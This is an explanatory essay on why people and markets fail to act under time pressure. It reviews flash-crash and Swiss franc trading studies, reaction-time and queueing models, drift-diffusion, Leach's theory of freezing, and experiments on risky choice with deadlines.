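Kirilenko and colleagues can explain the shortage of buyers by traders' limited risk-bearing capacity, without appealing to fear. Traders who buy in order to sell again soon limit how much they hold, because the price may drop before they find a buyer. On May 6, when the mutual fund company alone was selling 75,000 contracts, the High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000, and the Market Makers never more than 1,500. Neither group took on more than it had on the calmer days.

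At that day's prices, 4,000 contracts were worth about $220 million, so each further 1 percent fall would have cost the group holding them about $2.2 million. Once traders reach their limit, they will buy more only at a much lower price or after selling some of what they have. Kirilenko and colleagues use a theory by the economists Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang to explain why the limit is so low. Staying in the market all day is expensive, so market makers keep enough capacity for ordinary imbalances but not for rare, huge ones. A large enough burst of selling can then crash the price even without bad news or panic.

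The capacity explanation is a serious rival to psychological ones because it predicts missing buyers even if everyone is calm or all the trading is done by programs. It also predicts that traders will buy until they reach about their usual limit and then stop, whereas frightened traders should often stop well short of it. High-frequency traders fit this prediction well, since they built up 3,300 contracts and their usual limit was 3,000 to 4,000. They were also the traders least likely to be affected by fear in the moment, because their programs did the trading.

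Psychology can still affect trading through the limits, because people set them and a frightened manager can lower them during a crash. Money also isn't the only constraint, if the specialists of 1987 were right that more capital would have made little difference.

Limited capacity among market makers, who were never going to hold much for long, also doesn't explain why more long-term investors didn't buy at prices that soon looked like a bargain. These investors may not have noticed the prices in time, or they may have been afraid to buy. Long-term investors as a group sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. Other short-term traders bought most of the difference, probably while selling shares at the same time, which would have passed the selling on to the stock market.

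### The Swiss franc in January 2015

The best evidence that people aren't the first to stop trading in a crash comes from the currency market. They would be the first if fast markets paralysed people but not programs. Since 2011 the Swiss National Bank had held down the franc by promising to buy unlimited foreign currency, so that a euro would never cost less than 1.20 francs. At 9:30 a.m. London time on January 15, 2015, it announced without warning that it would stop. The franc rose by more than 30 percent against the euro within minutes.

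In *Judgment Day*, Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied trading on EBS, the main electronic platform for this exchange rate. More than 450 million euros' worth of buy orders, which they presume came mostly from the central bank, disappeared 15 seconds before the announcement. The price then hardly moved until 9:30:44, when the news had been public for 44 seconds.

Breedon and colleagues see this delay as a sign of surprise, which seems right. Forty-four seconds is very long for defensive freezing, but not for finding an announcement, reading it and believing it. Only a month earlier, the head of the central bank had promised to defend the cap with "utmost determination". A program that followed only prices would have had little to react to until they moved.

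EBS records whether each order came from a keyboard or directly from a computer, and it separates banks' programs from those of trading firms such as hedge funds. In each trade, one side supplies liquidity with a limit order that waits for someone to take it, and the other side consumes liquidity by taking it. The shares of euro-franc volume in the 23 minutes after the announcement were roughly as follows, with the trading firms' figures obtained by subtracting the other two from 100:

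| | Liquidity supplied | Liquidity consumed | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual traders | 51% | 21% | +30 |
| Banks' programs | 40% | 55% | −15 |
| Trading firms' programs | 9% | 24% | −15 |

Breedon, Chen and colleagues report in a post for the Bank of England's staff blog that manual traders were also net suppliers of liquidity over the whole day, while trading firms' programs were net consumers. Trading became more expensive no matter who supplied the liquidity, but the cost rose most when programs supplied it.

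When the franc rose, as with portfolio insurance in 1987, the danger came from programs that kept trading rather than from people who stopped. Banks' programs accounted for more than 79 percent of the franc's rise in the first 23 minutes. Many such programs carry out customers' orders or protect a bank against losses on its options. Breedon and colleagues estimate that hedging the ten largest dealers' options could have required about 4.5 billion euros of trades for every 1 percent move in the exchange rate.

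One of the manual traders was probably the central bank, which could have skewed the comparison. It seems to have returned shortly after 9:53 with buy orders worth about 4 billion euros, though few led to trades. But the table covers the period before that, when market participants generally agree that the bank stayed out. Breedon and colleagues also removed the day's likely central bank trades, which they identified partly by the round prices that the bank had favoured in the past, and programs still supplied less liquidity than before. *Judgment day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the later journal version, says a little more cautiously that algorithmic trading "appears to have contributed" to the deterioration, and that the central bank played an important role, more through signalling than through trading.

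### What a "manual" label can identify

"Manual" on EBS means that an order came from a keyboard. The data contain no identities, so the 51 percent could have come from hundreds of people or from a few. The table could look the same if nine in ten manual traders had done nothing while the rest bought every euro on offer. The label also doesn't show whose decision an order was, because a dealer can type in a customer's order or one that a program has recommended.

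When the trader entered the order also matters, because a limit order stays in the market until someone takes it or its owner cancels it. Suppose a trader entered an order at 9:25 to buy euros at a price well below the cap, then froze when the news came. If someone sells to her at 9:32, the data show her as a supplier of liquidity, and her failure to cancel would look like a brave decision to buy during the fall.

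Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, studied 37 large French stocks in 2013. They searched for moments when a price moved in one direction much faster than its normal ups and downs could explain, and found 148 small flash crashes. On average, a crash lasted nine and a half minutes and the price fell 1.35 percent. None triggered the exchange's trading halts. The French market regulator had sorted traders into specialist high-frequency firms, investment banks that did some high-frequency trading, and everyone else, whom Bellia and colleagues call slow traders.

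In 121 of the crashes, which hit stocks more or less in isolation, the banks' market makers bought from the sellers, though not enough to stop the fall. They lost an average of about 2,800 euros per crash. Bellia and colleagues estimate that the exchange's reward for supplying all the liquidity the sellers needed would have been about 28 euros. In the other 27 crashes, which happened on two days when many stocks fell together, the banks' market makers sold too, and slow traders bought. The market makers' withdrawal looks deliberate and, from their point of view, reasonable.

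It is less clear whether the slow traders chose to buy. They bought mostly through limit orders that they had posted well before the crash and had not moved in time. But Bellia and colleagues also write that slow traders took advantage of the lower prices, which sounds more like a choice. The profits don't show which description is right. In the isolated crashes, slow traders who dealt for themselves gained 1,375 euros on average. In the crashes across many stocks, slow traders' customers lost about 3,165 euros on average, but the results varied so much that the true average could be zero.

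The French data record when each trader posted or last changed an order, so we can distinguish orders that a person or program placed or changed during a crash from those left over from before it. Breedon and colleagues could not make the same comparison for the franc, because their data did not link waiting orders to types of trader.

The stronger evidence that people were active in the franc market is that manual traders consumed 21 percent of the liquidity. An order that takes someone else's offer goes through immediately or not at all, so somebody had to press a key at that moment. Over the whole day, manual traders' orders of this kind also moved the euro-franc rate towards its new lasting level more than those of either type of program did, although some of them may have come from the central bank. At least some people were therefore reading the situation and acting on it within minutes,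 but these figures don't show how many others were not.

The French regulator classified traders as "slow" based on how quickly and how often they cancelled their orders, so a slow trader could still use a program. Bellia and colleagues applied the same method as Kirilenko and colleagues to the 148 crashes, but found that high-frequency traders did change their behaviour substantially. The two studies define high-frequency traders differently, which may be one reason they disagree. The French group included investment banks, and some of its members had agreed to supply liquidity in return for lower fees, an arrangement with no equivalent in the E-mini. Another possible reason is that May 6, 2010 was unusual.

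### Declines in 2025 and 2026

Price charts of more recent fast moves do not show who was trading. A chart of the minutes after the false tariff headline of April 2025 would look the same whether the firms that stayed out were checking the story, had switched off their programs or had not noticed anything. The same is true of a chart of the Nasdaq's fall on November 5, 2026.

Studies of who did what tend to be published late, because they depend on confidential data from exchanges and regulators. The first version of *Judgement Day*, the Swiss franc study by Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2018), appeared three years after the event, and the working paper on the French crashes of 2013 is from 2020. Similar data for 2025 and 2026 could show which firms withdrew, in which second, and when they came back, but not their staff's state of mind. To tell a trader who was checking the news from one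 who was paralysed, an investigator would also need the firm's phone recordings, chat messages and keystrokes from those minutes, matched to the orders it cancelled or tried to send.

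## Theories of how lack of time leads to inaction

Trading records and interviews often don't show why someone did nothing. Theories of decision-making can narrow the possibilities because they make different predictions about who will fail to act, for how long, and what would help. An experiment or a good enough record could contradict these predictions.

### How fast people can respond

Simple reaction time is how long someone takes to make one known response to one expected signal. *Factors Affecting Reaction Time*, a literature review, cites a 1933 experiment in which men took an average of 220 milliseconds to press a key when a light came on, and women 260. Both reacted faster to sounds, at 190 and 200 milliseconds. Real tasks take longer, because people first have to work out what they are looking at. *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards* (Matheson, 2019) gives a range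 of 390 to 600 milliseconds to detect and react to a hazard. A trader who had already decided which key to press might just have managed to press it during the half-second drop of May 2010.

Choosing between responses adds time. Under Hick's law, which the psychologist W. E. Hick published in 1952, the time rises with the logarithm of the number of equally likely options:

T = a + b·log₂(n)

In this formula, n is the number of options, a is the time a choice takes with only one option, and b is the time added each time the number of options doubles. *Can’t This Thing Go Any Faster?* (Isaacs-Thomas, 2025) reports an estimate that people process about 10 bits of information per second, whatever the task. Picking one of two equally likely options takes one bit, so at that rate b would be about 0.1 seconds. If a is 0.2 seconds, to take an illustrative value, a person would need 0.3 seconds to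 choose between two options, 0.5 for eight and 0.8 for 64.

The law predicts that each doubling of the options adds the same amount of time, but Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection of verbal name codes*, point out that eye movements take equally long however many targets are possible. Even where the law holds, going from two options to 64 adds only half a second in the example, so a long menu of buttons can't by itself keep someone motionless for minutes. But the law covers clear signals with responses people have already learned. Working out what a falling price means is a different kind of task and can take far longer.

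People also respond later than usual to a signal that arrives while they are still choosing a response to the previous one. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. The usual explanation is that people can look at one thing while moving in response to another, but can choose only one response at a time.

Suppose that seeing a signal takes 0.1 seconds, choosing a response 0.2 and moving 0.1, or 0.4 seconds in total. If a second signal comes 0.05 seconds after the first, the person has seen it by 0.15 seconds but can't start choosing a response until 0.3, when she has finished her first choice. She completes the second response at 0.6 seconds, which is 0.55 seconds after the second signal instead of 0.4. When signals are this close together, shortening the gap by a millisecond should add a millisecond to the second response time. If it doesn't, people are not choosing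 strictly one at a time. Some psychologists think people can divide their capacity between two choices and make both more slowly.

These delays each last less than a second, so they can't explain why a person with one decision to make does nothing for three minutes. But they add up when decisions keep arriving.

### When the queue grows

The figures in this example are illustrative. A supervisor needs 20 seconds for each decision, so she can make three a minute. Normally one arrives every minute, and she is busy a third of the time. Then arrivals rise tenfold, about as much as trading volume did for the people who traded by hand in the 2010 crash. After five minutes:

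50 arrived − 15 decided = 35 waiting

If she works through the 35 waiting decisions in order, at 20 seconds each, the next one to arrive will wait nearly 12 minutes. Even if arrivals then drop back to one a minute, the backlog will shrink by only two a minute and take another 17.5 minutes to clear.

The order in which she handles decisions makes a large difference. Suppose a decision is useful only if she makes it within a minute of its arrival. If she takes the oldest first, she makes the first three in time and every later one too late, although she never stops working. If she always takes the newest and abandons the rest, she makes all 15 of her decisions in time. A conscientious person who refuses to drop anything can therefore make only a fifth as many useful decisions as someone who ignores most of the queue.

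Queues also form before arrivals exceed capacity, because decisions tend to come in bunches. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and decision times vary randomly, the average wait before she starts on a decision is

W = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

where λ is the number arriving per minute and μ is the number she can make. With μ at three, the wait is 10 seconds when one decision arrives per minute, 40 seconds when two arrive, and three minutes when 2.7 arrive. A team that keeps its supervisors busy 90 percent of the time to save money has very little room for a bad day.

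An overloaded person normally keeps working, so if the supervisor makes three decisions a minute when five arrive but none when 15 arrive, the cause is probably something other than lack of time. However, lack of time can stop decisions entirely if new arrivals themselves need attention. Suppose she spends two seconds checking whether each one is urgent. When ten arrive a minute, checking takes 20 seconds and leaves time for two decisions. When 30 arrive, checking takes the whole minute, so she makes no decisions.

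### How much evidence is enough

The queueing example gives every decision the same length. In the drift-diffusion model, the length depends on how much evidence a person wants before she commits herself. The model treats a choice between two options, such as selling and holding, as a running total. Each new piece of information moves the total towards one option or the other, and she decides when it reaches a threshold on either side. Over a very short time dt, the total x changes by

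dx = v·dt + s·dW

where v is how strongly the evidence favours one option on average, and s·dW is random noise. If the total starts at zero and the thresholds are at +A and −A, the results are

average time = (A/v)·tanh(Av/s²)

share of correct choices = 1 / (1 + e^(−2Av/s²))

When the evidence is perfectly balanced, v is zero and the average time is A²/s². The table gives illustrative results with s at 1, and with v at 1 when the evidence favours selling:

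| Threshold (A) | Average time if evidence favours selling | Correct choices | Average time if evidence is balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 seconds | 73% | 0.25 seconds |
| 1 | 0.76 seconds | 88% | 1 second |
| 3 | 2.99 seconds | 99.8% | 9 seconds |

Someone who faces a deadline can lower her threshold, the amount of evidence she needs before deciding. If she halves it from 1 to 0.5, she decides more than three times as fast but makes over twice as many mistakes. In some versions of the model, the threshold keeps falling as the deadline approaches, so she accepts weaker evidence over time. This predicts hasty action rather than freezing. The prediction would be wrong if people with clear evidence took longer to decide under a tight deadline than without one.

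Balanced evidence can delay decisions, but mainly for careful people, who have a high threshold for acting. It triples the decision time at a threshold of 3 but makes almost no difference at 0.5, because noise soon carries the total evidence to one side. Evidence that keeps reversing can delay careful people even longer. If it favours selling for two seconds and holding for the next two, the total climbs to 2, falls back to zero and starts again, so without noise it never reaches 3. A market that falls and rebounds every few minutes could keep a cautious trader waiting in the same way.

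The model also allows for other kinds of inaction. In a crash, a trader doesn't know her deadline in advance, so she may keep a high threshold and run out of time. And if one of her two options is to do nothing, a deadline can lead her to choose it hastily.

Time pressure also encouraged action in a large disaster exercise. Fradera (2015), in *How time pressure improves decision making in emergencies*, describes a two-day simulation in which nearly 200 professionals from 14 agencies responded to a plane crash over a city. On issues that needed more than two agencies, they were more likely to act successfully when they felt short of time. Without that pressure, they kept gathering information inside their own agencies. The suggested reason is anticipated regret, which leads people to put off a choice between bad options because they expect to regret whichever they pick. In the drift-diffusion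 model, this would mean keeping the threshold too high.

The exercise supports the model only moderately. The few issues compared may have differed in difficulty as well as urgency, and the participants were teams working over two days rather than individuals with seconds to act. One issue, the handover to the local authority, went well despite having no clear deadline, apparently because the team in charge had set it as an explicit goal.

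### Leach's theory: no time to make a plan

The drift-diffusion model assumes that a person already has options to choose between, whereas John Leach's theory starts with people who may have none, such as those on a sinking ship. In *Why people 'freeze' in an emergency*, Leach (2004) examined witness testimony, survivors' debriefings and official inquiries into shipwrecks and aircraft emergencies, and found that witnesses often described victims freezing. He attributed this to the time people need to process information when events unfold quickly. Freezing can also delay evacuation, which increases the danger and causes further delay.

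People rely on ready-made plans, which psychologists call schemas, for familiar situations. *When Disaster Strikes* (Robinson and Higgins, 2012) explains that people in an unfamiliar emergency have no suitable schema and must create a new response, which is hard to do in the time available. They may then do nothing, or use a schema meant for something else. On September 11, 2001, people in the World Trade Center shut down their computers before leaving because that was part of their routine for leaving work.

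Leach uses two components of a psychological model of how people control their actions. The contention scheduler selects routine actions in response to external cues. The supervisory attentional system takes over when routine actions won't achieve the goal, for example in a new situation. In Leach's account, lack of time inhibits the supervisory system during an emergency, so a trained person responds appropriately, while an untrained one acts out of habit or becomes paralysed. He regards the longer passivity of people whom rescuers have already reached as a form of dissociation, distinct from this early paralysis.

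In terms of the time budget, the theory predicts that a person will fail to act in time when

time to notice + time to find or build a plan + time to act > time budget

Suppose a person needs one second to notice an event, ten to form a plan and two to carry it out. The total is 13 seconds, which is too long if only eight are available. If rehearsal cuts planning to one second, the total drops to four.

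Leach also divides disasters into stages, but these describe the event and its aftermath rather than the steps of a decision. *Evacuation Models and Disaster Psychology* (Vorst, 2010) lists them as threat, warning, impact, recoil, rescue and the period after the trauma. The impact can last a split second in an explosion or days in a flood. Leach puts the recoil stage, in which reasoning returns, at around three days. In Vorst's summary, 10 percent of people are calm during the impact, 15 percent are overactive and 75 percent are apathetic and nervous. The 75 percent figure does not estimate how many people freeze, because someone can be apathetic and still follow the crowd to the exit.

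The claim about time is the easiest part of Leach's theory to test. If people are paralysed because they can't finish a plan, they should start moving once they have had time to make one. The theory therefore explains ten seconds of inaction better than three minutes. To explain longer inaction, Leach would need to show that the situation changes before people finish each plan, or that threat makes planning much slower.

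### Is lack of time really the cause?

There is some evidence that threat reduces people's capacity to think, but it also weakens the case that lack of time is the cause. Leach and a colleague tested the working memory of novice and experienced parachutists shortly before a jump, after landing, and on a day when they didn't jump. Both groups did worse before the jump, when nothing had gone wrong and they had no emergency decision to make, so fear or anticipation alone seems to have impaired their working memory.

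The parachutists recalled fewer words before the jump, but none of the words they gave were wrong. A lowered threshold would have produced more words, some of them wrong. Leach thinks they had trouble retrieving anything from long-term memory. They could also have been more cautious than usual and kept quiet about words they weren't sure of.

Leach uses these results to explain "no pull" deaths, in which a parachutist's main canopy fails and he does not open the reserve. These account for 11 percent of parachuting deaths. One of the dead had made more than 2,300 jumps, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that trained people respond appropriately. Leach argues that the parachutist has the right plan in memory but nothing in the air triggers it, so he still needs the supervisory system to start it. Hardwick (2019) similarly proposes that a stimulus prepares a habitual response without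 necessarily starting it. If this is right, a trader who has memorized "sell half at the limit" may also need an alarm that sounds at the limit, and should rehearse with it.

Leach and Louise Ansell tested 14 members of Britain's Royal Air Force on a two-week winter survival exercise in northern England, where they acted as if their aircraft had come down. *Why so many people perish needlessly in emergencies* (Jarrett, 2008) says the crew had to find locations on a map, which measured selective attention, and listen for lottery numbers in a dull ten-minute reading of numbers, which measured sustained attention. They did worse on the map task than colleagues who had stayed at the base, and worse than they had done earlier in a classroom. They also did worse at listening for numbers. Leach adds that they could still switch attention normally and that both problems cleared up within three days.

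This fits the idea that people in unfamiliar danger respond to whatever is in front of them instead of pursuing a goal. But the study provides little evidence about freezing. Its sample of fourteen was small, its tests measured attention rather than inaction, and nobody had to respond to an emergency within seconds. Hail, cold or poor sleep could have caused the same decline. The decline also took up to three days to clear, so a lack of time to react is unlikely to have caused it.

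A later survival study by Leach and a colleague is a little more relevant because it tested planning directly. People did worse on the planning part of the Tower of London puzzle, but no worse at doing two tasks at once. This suggests that the strain of survival affects planning more than some other abilities, though again it doesn't show that time pressure was responsible.

Another explanation, from Robinson and Bridges (2011) in *Survival*, is that the chemical changes of stress impair memory and attention. High levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, two of the brain's chemical messengers, can impair working memory, and so can the hormone cortisol. A sudden shock may be enough to impair thinking. *Startle, Freeze and Denial*, by Martin, Murray and Bates, cites experiments in which a strong startle impaired thinking and dexterity for up to 30 seconds. Stress can also make a lack of time worse,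 since a person who thinks more slowly needs more time.

An experiment could test whether stress or lack of time is the main cause of inaction by giving calm people very little time to solve an unfamiliar problem and frightened people plenty of time to solve the same one. The calm people should fail to act more often if lack of time is the main cause, and the frightened people should if it is stress.

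Some people who seem paralysed may not believe they are in danger. Robinson and Higgins mention a chemical fire in Pennsylvania in 1990, when 82 percent of those involved did not evacuate. Workers thought from experience that the fire wouldn't affect them, though some had been close enough to get burn holes in their jackets. Like the bond traders who ate steak during the 1987 crash, they hadn't realized they had a decision to make. A witness would find it hard to tell these workers from people who wanted to leave but couldn't think how, which is a problem for any theory based mainly on witness testimony.

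### Experts who recognize what to do

Gary Klein, an American psychologist, asked how some people make good decisions in seconds. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders about difficult fires and found that they rarely compared options. Klein developed the recognition-primed decision model to explain this.

In the model, a commander recognizes a fire as a familiar type. From that, he judges which signs to watch, what should happen next, what he can realistically achieve and what usually works. He imagines carrying out the usual action, and if he sees no serious problem, he goes ahead. Otherwise, he adjusts the action or imagines another until he finds one that would work. If the fire then behaves unexpectedly, he reconsiders what type of fire it is.

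A commander who acts on the first good enough idea can decide faster than one who compares several. If imagining each action takes five seconds, comparing eight takes 40 seconds, while a commander whose first idea is good enough needs only five. Fradera similarly says that time pressure encourages experts to match patterns instead of examining every possibility.

The model predicts that an expert's first idea will usually be a good one, and that time pressure will harm experts' decisions less than novices'. Evidence that experts' first ideas are no better than their later ones would count against the model. The original interviews are weaker evidence, because a commander who briefly compared two options may not remember doing so.

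Recognition also helps only if the current situation resembles past ones. The traders who expected a rebound in the week before the 1987 crash had recognized a pattern, but it was the wrong one. When nothing looks familiar, an expert has to build a plan like everyone else, and can then experience the paralysis Leach describes. This may happen more easily to traders, who may see only a few crashes in a career, than to fire commanders, who can attend many fires in a year.

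### When it pays to wait

Inaction can also be the best choice, if better information is about to arrive. Suppose a trader holds $10 million of shares whose price has just dropped sharply. She thinks it equally likely that the drop is an error, in which case the price will rise 4 percent from its present level, and that it is real, in which case the price will fall another 6 percent. A colleague can find out which within a minute, but the price will slip 1 percent in that minute either way. These figures are illustrative:

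| Choice | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Sell now | No further gain or loss | $0 |
| Hold whatever happens | ½ × (+4%) + ½ × (−6%) = −1% | −$100,000 |
| Wait a minute, then decide | ½ × (+4%) + ½ × (−1%) = +1.5% | +$150,000 |

If she had to choose between selling and holding, she should sell. But waiting for her colleague is better than either, because she can then hold if the drop is an error and sell if it is real.

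The advantage of waiting depends on getting an answer. If the colleague may not find out in time, and the trader would then sell at a 1 percent loss, the expected result of waiting is 2.5q − 1 percent, where q is the chance of an answer, so waiting beats selling immediately only if q is above 40 percent. A trader who waits with no particular source of information in mind may be losing money without gaining anything.

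The calculation also treats the cost of waiting as fixed. If many possible buyers wait for the same answer, the price may fall by much more than 1 percent in that minute.

This theory predicts that people will wait longer when they are likely to get a useful answer and waiting for it would do little harm, and that they will act once they have it. It fits well with the firms that returned to the market in 2010 as they finished checking their data, but it doesn't fit people who still do nothing after they get the answer.

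People can wait for information without consciously deciding to. *Approach-Avoidance Decisions Under Threat* discusses the possibility that defensive freezing gives an animal or person time to gather information. *Acute Stress Assessment From Excess Cortisol Secretion* leaves open whether the freeze reaction to sudden, unfamiliar events is a strategy or a breakdown in planning.

### Comparing the predictions

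The theories can all be right about different people, or about the same person at different moments. They differ most in what they expect when time gets short:

| Theory | What should happen when time is short | What would count against it as an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on reaction speed | Responses come up to about a second late | Minutes of inaction with one clear decision to make |
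| Overload | The person keeps working and misses what she can't reach | She stops, though she isn't busy sorting new arrivals |
| Evidence accumulation | Choices get faster and worse, unless the evidence is balanced or keeps reversing | Deadlines make people slower even when the evidence is clear |
| Leach's theory | People without a ready response do nothing or fall back on habit | Rehearsal makes no difference, or paralysis continues long after there was time to plan |
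| Recognition-primed decisions | Experts act quickly, sometimes on the wrong pattern | Experts' first ideas are no better than their later ones |
| Value of waiting | People wait while a useful answer is on its way | They go on waiting after it arrives |

Slow reactions can't explain why the trader watched her screen for three minutes when her instructions were to sell. Overload is also unlikely, because she had only one decision to make. She had a plan, so Leach's theory fits only if she failed to retrieve the plan or nothing triggered it. In that case, an alarm at the limit should help. If she was waiting to find out whether the price was real, an alarm should make little difference, but a quick way to check the price should help. If she had set her threshold for acting too high because she dreaded making a mistake, a firm deadline might get her to sell.

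## Experiments on choosing under time pressure

One way to test these theories is to give people the same choice with different amounts of time. Simply recording how long people take can mislead, because hard choices take longer and also produce more mistakes, which makes slow thinking look harmful. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) avoided this problem by asking people to choose between lotteries and randomly varying how much they lost by taking longer. They found that taking more time reduced errors. Whether people who are short of time stop choosing altogether is a separate question.

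### Speeding up, looking at less, and switching rules

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, traced what people looked at while they chose. They showed 16 students at Duke University sets of four gambles. The gambles in a set shared the same four outcome probabilities but had different payoffs, from one cent to $9.99. The screen hid the four probabilities and 16 payoffs behind 20 boxes. Each box opened only while the mouse pointer was inside it, so the program could record what each student looked at, in what order and for how long.

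Each student made 40 choices, half without a time limit and half with 15 seconds to look. Payne and colleagues then repeated the experiment with ten other students and a 25-second limit.

| | No limit | 15 seconds | No limit (second group) | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times a student opened a box | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Total time spent looking (seconds) | 25.7 | 8.1 | 26.2 | 12.8 |
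| Time per look (seconds) | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of that time spent on the most likely outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |

Both groups sped up, but this made up for only a small part of the lost time. At their unhurried pace, the first group could have opened about 12 boxes in 8.1 seconds. They opened about 17, half as many as without a limit. They also concentrated more on the most likely outcome. In the 25-second group, this shift was weaker and could have been due to chance.

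Only the 15-second group seems to have changed how they chose. The thorough method is to multiply each of a gamble's payoffs by its probability and add up the results, which mostly means looking at one gamble at a time. A simpler rule is to compare all four gambles on the most likely outcome and take the one that pays most, which means looking at one outcome across several gambles. With 15 seconds, students looked across gambles more and divided their time less evenly between outcomes. With 25 seconds they did neither, possibly because 23 looks are enough to see all 20 boxes once, but 17 are not.

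Payne and colleagues therefore suggested that people adapt by first speeding up, then looking at less information, and finally switching to a simpler rule. The evidence for this order is fairly weak, because it comes from comparing two small groups with different time limits rather than following individuals through the steps. The switch was also small. On a scale from −1 to +1, the students' pattern of looking moved from −0.22 to −0.28, which narrowly missed statistical significance. But Pachur (2022) cites two later studies in which people also relied more on simple rules under time pressure.

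Switching to a simpler rule can be the right thing to do. In a computer simulation by Payne and colleagues, several simple rules beat the thorough method when time was very short, because looking quickly at every gamble worked better than fully evaluating some and ignoring the rest. The students did choose worse with a 15-second limit. Their score fell from 0.62 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 is choosing at random and 1 is always choosing the gamble with the highest average payoff. But almost all of the loss came in the first 20 choices, and in the last 20 they did about as well with the limit as without one.

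However, this experiment could not have detected paralysis. After 15 seconds the computer beeped and the boxes stopped opening, but the student could still take as long as they needed to choose.

### When speed pays

Kocher and Sutter (2006), in *Time is money*, used a guessing game in which the player whose number is closest to a set fraction of the group's average wins, so everyone has to guess what the others will guess. Players under high time pressure earned less than those under low pressure and took longer to approach the solution theory predicts. But when faster answers paid more, players under high pressure decided much more quickly without deciding worse. In a passage quoted by Decision Science News, Kocher and Sutter suspect that the chance to earn more made people concentrate harder.

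A falling market usually has no fixed deadline, but each moment of delay can cost money. The paper *When time is money* reports two experiments with this kind of pressure. People generally adapted well, but those whose goal was accuracy had a lower expected payoff than those whose goal was to save effort. A manager who tells a trader to put accuracy first may therefore slow her decisions and reduce her earnings.

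### Gambling on gains and losses

If time pressure changes how much risk people take, it could affect whether a trader sells or holds. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011), in *Tempus Fugit*, had 176 students in Amsterdam choose between risky options with real money. Half had four seconds for each choice, and the others had a minute, far more than they needed. Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, ran four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. They gave some people at most seven seconds to choose and made others wait seven or 20 seconds before answering.

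| How often people gambled | Kocher: ample time | Kocher: 4 seconds | Kirchler: forced wait | Kirchler: 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instead of taking a sure gain | 26% | 28% | 67% | 61% |
| Instead of taking a sure loss | 53% | 40% | 46% | 53% |

Levels of gambling for gains are hard to compare between the two studies, because most of Kirchler's gambles paid more on average than the sure amount, while those in Kocher's columns paid the same. But the studies clearly disagree about losses. Kocher and colleagues found that time pressure made people gamble less to avoid a loss, and the published version, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013), reports the same from two experiments. Kirchler and colleagues found in all four experiments that people under pressure gambled more.

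The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured different things. In one of the Austrian experiments, Kirchler and colleagues added a third group with no time limit. When facing losses, this group gambled 45 percent of the time, as did the seven-second group, while those who had to wait 20 seconds gambled 40 percent of the time. So the difference came from the wait. Seven seconds may hardly have felt short, since Kocher's students typically took a little under six seconds when they had a minute. Kocher's experiment is therefore a better test of time pressure than Kirchler's, which is closer to a test of the effect of a forced pause.

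Selling a falling share is like taking a sure loss, and holding it is like gambling. If Kocher's result also holds in markets, time pressure should make a trader more likely to sell, but the trader who froze did not sell.

Kocher and colleagues also found that hurried people were swayed by whatever stood out. They were 17 percentage points more likely to avoid an option because it included a visible loss, and 25 points more likely to choose one because it included a visible gain, though both choices lowered their average payoff. The computer showed half of the students the average payoff of each option, which reduced each mistake by about 12 points. This also helped people with ample time, so the benefit isn't specific to time pressure, but the information is easy to put on a screen.

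In both studies nearly everyone made a choice. The groups with a seven-second limit in Kirchler's study left between 2.5 and 6.2 percent of choices unanswered. Kocher and colleagues excluded students from any measure on which they missed the deadline. This removed four to eight of the 176 students from each measure, except for a list of seven choices with 30 seconds for the whole list, where it removed 20.

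### Who runs out of time

A later experiment looked more closely at people who don't finish a list. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2018), in *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects*, gave 379 students in Munich two lists of 12 risky choices, with 120 seconds for one list and 80 for the other. These limits were 20 percent below the typical time people took in trial runs. Each student also had seven minutes for each of two similar lists. If the computer picked an unanswered choice for payment, the student got the worst possible outcome.

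Ninety students ran out of time under pressure, compared with three when students had seven minutes. These 90 were the more careful decision-makers. With plenty of time, they spent longer on their 24 choices than the others did (324 seconds compared with 221) and chose options with better average payoffs. Under pressure they also chose well at first, but they spent too long on the early choices and had to rush the later ones until time ran out. Among the half of the students who were slower when unhurried, 37 percent ran out of time under pressure, compared with 11 percent of the faster half. Scores on an unhurried reasoning test made almost no difference.

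The 90 students seem to have been overloaded rather than paralyzed, since on average they made about 21 of the 24 choices and missed the ones at the end. They resemble a conscientious supervisor who takes every decision in order and is late for most of them. In the drift-diffusion model, they set a high threshold for evidence and didn't lower it soon enough. Telling them how many seconds to spend on each choice would probably help more than telling them to keep calm.

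The experiment also tested whether people under pressure still go for what stands out. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues say that it replicated the earlier finding, but time pressure raised the avoidance of visible losses by only about one percentage point, compared with the 17 found previously, and did not significantly change the attraction of visible gains. Students could divide their time between choices in this experiment, so few choices may have been as rushed as those with a four-second limit.

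Researchers studying time pressure often leave out people who miss the deadline. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues mention a dispute over whether time pressure makes people more cooperative, in which critics objected that the original studies had excluded about half of the participants for this reason. Anyone who was paralysed would be among those excluded. Results can therefore suggest that people choose well under pressure partly because researchers dropped those who didn't choose.

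### Does time pressure make people put off choosing?

The experiments on risk penalized people for failing to choose. Shoppers can usually leave without buying anything, so consumer researchers have studied inaction more directly. Across seven studies in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, Dhar (1997) found that people are more likely to put off a choice when no option has a decisive advantage. For example, someone who likes one apartment for its size and another for its location may not rent either.

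In five studies, Dhar and Nowlis (1999), in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, found that time pressure made people less likely to put off a difficult choice between options with different strengths. It did not have this effect when the choice was easy.

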